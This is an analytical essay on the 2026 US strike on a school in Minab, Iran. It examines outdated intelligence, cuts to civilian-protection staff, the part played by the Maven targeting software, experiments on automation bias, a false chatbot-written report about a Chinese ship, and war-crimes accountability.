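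CNN reported a more serious failure in July. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) that the alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

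Commanders could have used the warnings that records were old to decide which targets analysts should check again. Such a warning would not have shown that the Minab building was a school. If most of the records were old, most of them presumably carried the same warning, so Minab would not have stood out. Suppose that 700 of the first 1,000 targets had a warning and that checking each one again took half an hour (both numbers are invented). Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would have finished the 350 hours of work in less than two days, or in a week if each check took four times as long.

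The United States chose the date of the attack and had been planning it for weeks, so it is hard to see why the fixed targets could not have been given that time for review. Naval buildings would still have been there a week later. There may have been a case for hitting Iran's leaders or its missile launchers at once, but doing so would not have required striking every other target the same morning.

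Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence supports this, since a web search would have shown the school.

### The missing civilian-protection staff

After deadly mistakes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress told the Pentagon in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up a programme to do so. Its teams worked with commanders on target planning and helped make sure that targets were military, according to Michigan Public (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the programme once had about 200 people, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

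Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff by about 90%. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg, says fewer than 20 people remained in the whole department and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Central Command later refilled a few of the posts for operations in Iran.

The date of the cuts is unclear. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in March that they happened in February 2026. AP says they followed Hegseth's arrival at the Pentagon, and Newswav reports that Wes Bryant, a targeting specialist who worked at the centre, was forced out in 2025. If the cuts came in 2025, the teams lost about a year of work before the war. If most of the staff stayed until February 2026, they had months to find the school and didn't, which would weaken the argument that the cuts caused the strike.

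Bryant told AP that the centre had been working on the Pentagon's "no-strike lists", which record protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, until the cuts stopped the work. The lists were well known to be out of date. An updated list might have saved the school in Minab, because a separate search for civilian buildings could have contradicted the DIA's label.

A former Pentagon official seems to have overstated the case in telling AP that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Even at full strength, Central Command's ten people would have had 100 targets each on the first day alone, and the wrong label had gone uncorrected since before the cuts. The cuts removed one of the few checks that didn't start from the target record, but no public evidence shows that the old staff would have reached this building in time.

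### What part did Maven play?

Published accounts of AI's role seem to contradict each other, partly because of their headlines. Albergotti wrote in Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, while according to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI.

| Account | Who is speaking | Main cause | Maven's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or failed to record them | No part in the error |
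| CNN, July | Three people familiar with the matter | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Not stated |
| Bloomberg, September | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review | Old records, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI | Recommended the site and didn't flag the old record |
| Palantir, September | The maker of Maven | Not stated | No evidence that the software was at fault |
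| David Petraeus, October | A retired general giving his own view | Not stated | Helped with targeting, but a person decided |

Bloomberg's sources were closest to the inquiry. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some people at Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

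"Recommended" could mean that Maven found the building by itself, or only that it ranked a building already on the target list. The second is more likely. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Either way, the false label was in the military's records before Maven used it.

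So Semafor's sources could be right about where the error began and Bloomberg's about how it got through. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search far more information than people can. That may be true of software set to check for schools. The software in use on 28 February either didn't check for one or didn't find it. According to EconoTimes, it also cut the time needed to build target lists from hours to minutes.

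Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If some of Maven's users believed that the software identified such deficiencies, they were relying on it for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. Palantir's statement that the software was not at fault could still be true in the narrow sense that Maven worked as designed. The company has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

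Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, military planners also assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was spread thin. In Minab, by contrast, some of the people involved relied on software to verify the site.

Claude's role, if it had one, is even less clear. Investigators considered whether AI models were to blame, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The officials said Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. No public report says Claude summarised the Minab file or ranked the site.

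Petraeus said in October that a person had made the final decision, though he was not speaking from inside knowledge. He is very likely right, because Maven can't launch a Tomahawk. The Washington Post reports that a three-star commander usually approves targets, but it isn't public which officer approved this one, how long that officer spent on it or what the screen showed. A full DIA review of the imagery and other intelligence might have answered some of these questions, but Cohen says the Pentagon had not asked for one as of early July.

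### What Minab means for Maoz's argument

The LessWrong reply's comparison between Minab and Maoz's scenario only partly holds. In both cases, software proposes a target that looks legitimate, a person approves it and children die. But in Maoz's example, the software has taken the hospital into account and the operator doesn't know that it has. In Minab, as far as anyone has reported, neither the software nor the people who approved the strike had information about the school.

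A perfectly transparent Maven would therefore probably not have helped. An officer who asked why Maven had recommended the building would have learned that the DIA listed it as a Guard naval facility and that the Guard's navy was a priority. That explanation would have been complete and accurate, but it would have given the officer no new reason to refuse. An image model that marked the building as a likely school could have stopped the strike, even if nobody could explain how it had reached that label.

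CNN's account also fits poorly with Maoz's argument. If commanders saw warnings about old intelligence and went ahead, they had a reason to doubt their targets before the strike. In that case, their approval was a poor safeguard because they didn't act on the warnings, and understanding the software's aims better would not have changed that.

The strongest evidence for Maoz's argument is that some staff thought Maven would flag outdated records. They misunderstood their own system, which is part of what he fears. But their mistake was to assume Maven had a function it lacked, and Palantir could have corrected that with a sentence in the manual. Central Command could also have tested Maven with an outdated record to see whether Maven flagged it.

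The case fits Maoz's broader conclusion that a person's approval can be much weaker than it sounds. Analysts reviewed the site several times, officers at Central Command prepared the strike, and someone with the authority to stop it let it go ahead. The analyst who had recognised the school in 2019 was not involved, and the people who were involved could not see the note through the target database.

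## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Some people involved in the Minab strike expected Maven to flag outdated records. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance since the 1990s as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it has not flagged. This bias matters to Maoz's argument because it could make human approval a weak safeguard even if the software were perfectly transparent.

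### How automation bias works

The bias may lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Suppose a program marks possible clinics on a map. An officer who has learned to rely on the marks will look closely at the marked buildings and pass quickly over the rest, including a clinic that the program failed to find. Without the program, the officer might have looked at that building more carefully, so a tool that finds most clinics can put the ones it misses in more danger.

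Time pressure makes both mistakes more likely. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on drones that fly alongside a piloted aircraft, describes a hypothetical drone that gives the pilot a list of targets during combat. If the drone's AI has wrongly labelled a civilian aircraft as an enemy, the pilot may miss the error in the rush.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on software more than its reliability warrants, so agreeing with a machine is not in itself a sign of bias. An officer who accepts 99 of 100 proposals may be reviewing them well if 99 are right, but not if only 90 are.

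### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Kahn and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most of these rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

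Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, because people have no reason to switch when an adviser agrees with them. If the advice was wrong half the time, it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds, so people switched in up to 46% of disagreements.

When the adviser was an algorithm, people's chance of switching varied with their familiarity with AI. It was 19% for the least familiar, peaked at 29% for people with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge trust AI without seeing its limits. But they counted good and bad switches alike, so the peak doesn't show that this group made more mistakes. Their results for people who had done badly when practicing are better evidence that knowledge helps. As these people's background in AI increased,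 the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare and reminded participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

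| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about the missile when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were right 65% of the time at first, so a robot that contradicted them at random was wrong in about 65% of its objections. They followed it in two cases out of three, and so did worse than a coin toss. The robot's agreement was just as uninformative, but participants who heard it became about 16 percentage points more confident.

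The robot's appearance had little effect. People changed their identifications in 68% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Targeting software doesn't look human either, but that probably does little to stop reviewers from deferring to it.

In the second experiment, participants' average confidence in their first answers was 56 out of 100, and they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Switching to the robot's answer is sensible for someone who is unsure and thinks the robot is better. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability, which nothing in the experiment supported, and they couldn't discover this because nobody told them which answers had been right. An officer who never learns who was in a building after a strike is similarly unable to discover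 that their trust in a targeting system is misplaced.

A more recent study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), followed 62 American military cadets through a three-month course in a simulated command centre. Each cadet had an assistant that helped to gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

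At the end, the cadets faced an invented wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options. Saving all the soldiers meant about 4 million deaths, and saving all the civilians meant about 6 million. After each cadet gave a first answer, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 whose assistant was a robot and 10 of the 21 whose assistant was a person. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

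The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measures how much advice influences people's answers, not how well they catch errors. Every cadet received advice, so it is also unclear how many would have changed their answer simply because they were asked again.

The nearly equal figures for robots and people suggest that much of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this, because a human analyst described as extensively trained persuaded people more often than an algorithm described the same way. A commander can approve a staff officer's list without checking it as easily as a machine's, and software adds to this problem mainly by producing longer lists.

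### What volunteers can show about trained officers

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else at this task.

That defence is hard to accept, because their participants could barely do the task. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5. A trained operator would do much better and so would have more reason to resist bad advice. Even in this study, people who got every practice round right switched their answers 18% of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

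Unlike the participants, officers can also ask for another image, call the analyst who wrote the file, or postpone the strike. Because the experiments offered no further evidence to look for, they can't show how often an officer would look for it.

Other differences could make officers more likely than the participants to accept a machine's mistakes. The participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas an officer using Maven may see the proposal first and never form a separate opinion. An officer also has more reason to trust a system that has been right for months than a participant had to trust a robot they met an hour earlier.

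Trained crews can also miss a machine's mistakes. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in a decision aid and continued because the organisation routinely relied on the automatic settings. The over-reliance was partly organisational policy, which training individual operators would not have fixed.

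The experiments are therefore good evidence that the bias exists and that uncertainty and a good reputation for the machine make it stronger. They don't reliably show how strong it is in a real targeting cell, so the 67% figure is not a sound estimate for Iran.

### How many mistakes get through

The number of wrong targets that pass review depends on three things:

Wrong targets approved = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

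Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss 40% of the wrong ones (these figures are invented). The reviewers would then approve 20 wrong targets (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40).

Improving the software may help less than expected, because it can also change how carefully people review targets and how many they have to review. Suppose a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but reviewers trust it more and miss 80% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 proposed targets, 16 wrong ones would get through, hardly fewer than before. If the new version proposed 3,000 targets, the number would rise to 48. Horowitz and Kahn's results make the increase in trust plausible, since people switched their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

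The formula also treats all mistakes as equally easy to catch. Some are misreadings that a reviewer can spot by looking at the picture, such as when the software labels a tractor as a missile launcher. Others come from a faulty record that both the software and the reviewer rely on, as in Minab.

Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong targets in the first example are misreadings and 20 are record errors. Each reviewer catches 80% of the misreadings that reach them. They catch none of the record errors unless they check a separate source, such as a local business directory, in which case they catch 75%.

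| Review (invented figures, rounded) | Misreadings left | Record errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Two reviewers, same record | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Three reviewers, same record | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Two reviewers, one with a separate source | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The first reviewer misses 26 of the 50 mistakes, or 52%. A commander who assumed that the second reviewer would miss 52% of those 26 would expect about 14 to remain, but 21 do. A third reviewer catches only one more, and a fourth would catch almost none. Two reviewers catch 15 more mistakes when one of them has a separate source than when both rely on the same record.

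More transparent software might help reviewers catch more of the misreadings, but not the 20 record errors.

### The Chinese ship

Human checks failed twice before catching a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials discovered the mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

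The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Its answer drew on both public information and classified intercepts, but it was wrong about what the ship carried. The analyst went back to AI for help in writing this up in the usual format for intelligence reports.

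Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official said the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error and missed it. The commanders had the next chance. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they treated the report as accurate. The second use of AI probably made the error harder for them to catch. Most people know that chatbots make things up, so a raw chatbot answer might have prompted questions, but a report in the usual format looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence.

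Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming centre at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to pass on how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

Officials caught the error shortly before the operation, when they looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to a Special Operations Command analyst, but the other summaries credit officials and say that such an analyst wrote the report, so the newspaper has probably confused the analyst with the officials. In the terms of the table above, these officials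 were the reviewers with a separate source. Rereading the finished report more carefully would not have helped, because it was clear and complete even though it was false.

Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer look. If it was a routine step before any boarding, the military has a working safeguard, but the crew may have avoided a boarding only by luck, because one officer happened to have doubts. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN either.

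Officials may have checked the claim partly because of what it said. A Chinese ship with nuclear components would be an extraordinary find, and acting on it could have started a war. Keating recalls a similar case from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it to his superiors. Petrov and the officials in 2026 each faced a single alarming claim. A mistake about one naval building on a list of a thousand naval targets is much easier to miss, because nothing about the building seems unusual.

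This case is known because someone caught the mistake, so it is weak evidence of how often people do. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but not how many or whether anyone noticed them in time. They also said the military has no common standard for checking AI-generated information. A boarding party would have discovered the mistake when it opened the cargo, though perhaps too late to prevent a clash with China, whereas a missile can destroy the evidence of a mistake.

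### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known account of reviewers who stopped checking comes from Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify Hamas members as bombing targets. According to Keating, they did so despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong.

One user of the system described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, and claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An intelligence officer said the targets never ended and another 36,000 were always waiting. If 10% of 36,000 identifications were wrong and reviewers caught none of the errors, 3,600 people would have become targets by mistake.

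The Israeli military disputed the account when it appeared, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. That rule could have existed and the soldiers' account of what they did could still be true, since requiring an examination doesn't prevent it from lasting 20 seconds.

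The soldiers' account does not fit automation bias very well, because people with that bias trust a machine too much without realising it. The user who spoke of a stamp of approval knew how little the review contributed, and added that it saved a lot of time. If commanders also knew about the 10% error rate and left the procedure as it was, they had decided to accept those errors. Teaching reviewers about bias would not have changed that decision.

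Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. At 20 seconds each, reviewing even 100 targets a day takes only 33 minutes. The reviewer may have spent the rest of the day on other steps for the same targets, but on these figures each review could have been several times longer.

### The argument that people cannot keep up

Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the U.S. Army War College, argue in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human control will fail in high-intensity war no matter how well the military trains people. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt gets too fast for them, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, blouses and hats.

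The argument is that more sensors, more autonomous systems and more complex networks produce a growing number of urgent decisions. People decide much more slowly than machines, so a queue forms, and each delay makes the next decision more out of date. The people working through the queue can't slow the flow, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise.

Hill and Gerras describe three ways officers might weaken human review while their organisation can still say that a human is in control. Officers can bundle many small recommendations into one approval, which in practice moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". They can accept recommendations without proper scrutiny, as in the 20-second reviews the essay cites. Or they can change the software's settings without permission, for example to show less information about each decision or let the machine handle more cases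 alone. Hill and Gerras conclude, with regret, that lethal systems which act without human intervention are probably inevitable.

They also suggest that a machine built to weigh the risk to people might make more compassionate choices than a human with a decision aid. They cite a study by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with targets, reviewers could become less careful about the people on a machine's list, but a hiring study is weak evidence for that.

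Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) offers the best reply, although she did not write it as one. She agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias, because they control their own training, equipment testing and procedures. They also have decades of experience with highly automated systems.

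Her example is the launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy's manual tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" during the launch. They keep their hands off the stick because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, but they watch closely and remain responsible. On this view, a force should work out which tasks a machine does better and keep people for the judgments that need them, instead of requiring human approval of everything.

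The example works well partly because a launch is a narrow task whose result everyone sees within seconds. The Navy knows how far to trust the computer because it can count good launches and crashes. Targeting rarely produces such clear results, so an armed force has much less basis for deciding when its people should stay out of the loop.

Kahn's approach still answers Hill and Gerras when people control how fast targets come up for review. They can do this with a list of buildings or names, but not with incoming missiles. For example, sixty reviewers working ten hours a day could have reviewed Lavender's 36,000 waiting targets in ten days, spending ten minutes on each.

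The sitcom scene supports this reply better than it supports the essay. The belt speeds up again because the supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, doesn't know about the ones in Lucy's hat, and calls out "Speed it up a little". A commander who hears how many targets the staff approved, but not how many were wrong, could easily give the same order.

Removing the reviewers would also raise the share of missed mistakes in the formula above to 100%. If reviewers were catching almost nothing, this would hardly matter, and the force would gain speed. If they were catching half of the mistakes, removing them would double the number of wrong targets that get through. Hill and Gerras give no error rate for any system and no catch rate for its reviewers, so readers can't tell from their essay which case describes a real targeting cell.

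## Who answers for a mistaken strike

A reviewer who catches few mistakes may still be worth keeping if the role means that someone has to answer for each strike. In Horowitz's account of the Pentagon's rules, the person who makes the decision is also accountable for it. Requiring approval identifies that person, but criminal law considers what people knew or intended as well as what they did. An officer who approved a target because of a wrong record may not have known about the error.

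### When an unlawful attack is a war crime

An army can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. Prisoners of war have a right to musical instruments, for example, but no war-crimes law appears to punish a camp that takes them away, as Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike*. Only serious violations are war crimes, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Definition of War Crimes*. The person responsible must also have had a guilty state of mind.

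Rona, a law professor who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, considers three rules that the strike on the Minab school may have broken. The ban on deliberate attacks on civilians probably doesn't apply if the attackers honestly believed the school was part of the naval base. The ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain doesn't apply either, because planners who don't know that a building is a school expect no such harm. The third rule requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying the target, and Rona thinks the United States almost certainly breached it.

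The drafters of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, left that duty out of their list of war crimes because they thought it too vague to justify criminal punishment. Breaking the rule that best describes what went wrong in Minab is therefore not a crime in itself under the treaty. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a gross failure to verify a target can still be evidence of a guilty state of mind. In Bo's view, the failure in Minab was so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny having accepted the risk.

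Lawyers disagree about how much a person must have known to be guilty of a war crime. According to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), international judges have held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". The US military generally uses the word only for deliberate acts.

| State of mind | Example | Breach of the law of war | War crime, international judges' reading | War crime, US military's reading |
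|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | An officer knows the building is a school and strikes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | An officer knows of a substantial risk that it is civilian and strikes it anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negligence | An officer should have checked but is unaware of the risk | Yes | No | No |
| Honest mistake | An officer makes every feasible check, and all of them indicate a base | No | No | No |

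A careless officer who never suspects a problem commits no war crime on either reading, even though the officer's country has broken the law and owes reparations.

CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence is the strongest public evidence of recklessness, but old records can still be correct. Suppose again that 700 targets had a warning and that 1% of them had become civilian (both numbers are invented). Each strike would then have a 1% chance of hitting a civilian building, and a court might not call that risk substantial. But a commander who approved all 700 should have expected about seven such mistakes, and the chance of at least one would have been 99.9%. A court might therefore convict the commander if it considered the whole list, even if it would acquit after considering only one strike.

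An American prosecution would face further obstacles. The military's criminal code contains no specific war crimes, and a retired military lawyer who doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful told Kumar's readers, in effect, that murder and manslaughter charges fit targeting decisions badly. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) suggests charging neglect of duty under Article 92 of the code, which would require prosecutors to prove only that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it. However, the code applies to service members, not to a civilian defence secretary. The charge would also be easiest to prove against someone with a narrow, written duty, such as keeping one database entry current, and much harder to prove against whoever decided how quickly to strike a thousand targets.

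Rona proposes charges under the US War Crimes Act instead. The act incorporates a 1907 rule that armies must take all necessary steps to spare buildings used for religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't mention schools, so Rona has to argue that a school in an Islamic republic serves such purposes, which a defence lawyer would surely contest. The act has no time limit when victims have died, so a future administration could still bring a case. Rona thinks the International Criminal Court could not prosecute because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

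### When a commander is responsible

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were about to commit war crimes and did not try to stop them. They are also responsible if they fail to punish such crimes afterwards. The treaty version, in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, covers a commander who "should have known" and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures". According to the ICRC, superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can be liable, but they are required to take only steps within their power.

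Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the analyst, the targeting officer and the missile crew were all merely careless, none of them committed a war crime, so their commander had none to prevent. Maven is software, so it is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A commander who trusts it too much is answerable for their own decisions, but the doctrine doesn't make them answerable for Maven's mistakes.

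Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they commit themselves, such as ordering an attack recklessly. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the Minab strike are more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. Missile crew members would be guilty only if they knew the order was unlawful or if it was obviously so, and coordinates for a naval base would not have looked unlawful. Rona suggests that prosecutors could use Hegseth's criticism of "stupid rules of engagement" against him, but they would have to show that his words led to changes in the rules and that those changes led to the strike.

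In Minab, the relevant knowledge was also split between the analyst who flagged the site in 2019 and the commanders who reportedly saw warnings years later. Together they knew enough to stop the strike, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular defendant knew.

### Does accountability require understanding?

Philosophers have long worried that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. If Maoz is right that operators can't know what goal an AI system is pursuing, an officer who approves its plan may have almost no control over the outcome.

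Organisations may blame such a person anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error.

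In a similar case from the same region, the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The ship's computer had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The display showed altitude only as a number, so the sailors had to work out under pressure whether the airliner was rising or falling. The crew made the mistake, but a better display might have prevented it.

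Blame can also shift from people to software, as in Erfan's headline about Minab. A commander who bypassed a warning would benefit if the public remembered only the headline. Rona adds that people who are hard to hold responsible have less reason to prevent mistakes.

The LessWrong reply to Maoz also applies its cruise missile comparison to accountability. An officer who knows how the missile performs, how it fails and which rules govern its use is accountable for deciding to fire it. On this view, armed forces should test AI systems thoroughly enough, and publish enough of the results, for officers to make the same kind of informed decision about software.

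This is close to existing law, which concerns what a commander knew about the target and the risk, not about the machinery. It also seems fair, since people hold a driver responsible for speeding on worn tyres whether or not the driver understands how an engine works. But the argument requires performance figures for Maven, and it is unclear whether anyone has them.

Engineers can measure a missile's accuracy on a test range as the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots land. That radius should be roughly the same over any country unless an enemy interferes with the guidance. The error rate for proposed targets, however, depends heavily on the records behind them. An officer would need to know, for instance, how often buildings with ten-year-old records have since changed use. The Pentagon has published no such figure. Its 2024 accuracy figure for Maven concerns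 image labels, and no results from its tests of Claude appear to be public.

Even a precise-looking confidence score may not help a commander judge a strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an AI system recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The commander did not build or review the system and can't fully audit it, and Australian doctrine has not yet set out what standard applies. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators later checked 1,000 targets with scores near 0.94 and found that only 800 were correct. A score of 0.94 would then mean a one-in-five chance of a mistake, rather than the about one in seventeen it implies.

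Such a check is possible only if someone finds out after the strike what was at each target. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such an assessment matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without an assessment afterwards, he said, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

The LessWrong reply is therefore right in principle, but Maven doesn't appear to meet its conditions. If officers have to use the system without reliable figures, they have a fair excuse for errors that testing would have revealed, and more of the responsibility belongs to whoever put the system into service untested. But they have no such excuse for failing to check a fixed building when the strike could have waited, because checking it required no knowledge of Maven.

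### The investigation that nobody has published

President Trump immediately denied American responsibility for the Minab strike, according to Kumar, and publicly blamed Iran. But a US official told the AP, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been struck. By 11 March investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

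The Pentagon then opened a formal inquiry under a general from outside the chain of command. The investigators were expected to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public. Such an inquiry establishes facts and recommends further action, but it can't convict anyone. An unnamed official said the inquiry would determine "how this mistake happened". Kumar argues that the investigators should also ask whether anyone was reckless, which the word "mistake" tends to rule out.

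The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a defence official told CNN that it was still going on. Another official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination, Cohen reports.

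Cohen's other sources gave a less innocent account of the delay. They said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interview findings, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid further mistakes. The military had also completed only two of the three usual stages of its damage assessment. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence, and the sources called its absence unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One source said leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a damage assessment undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The official who defended the delay said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

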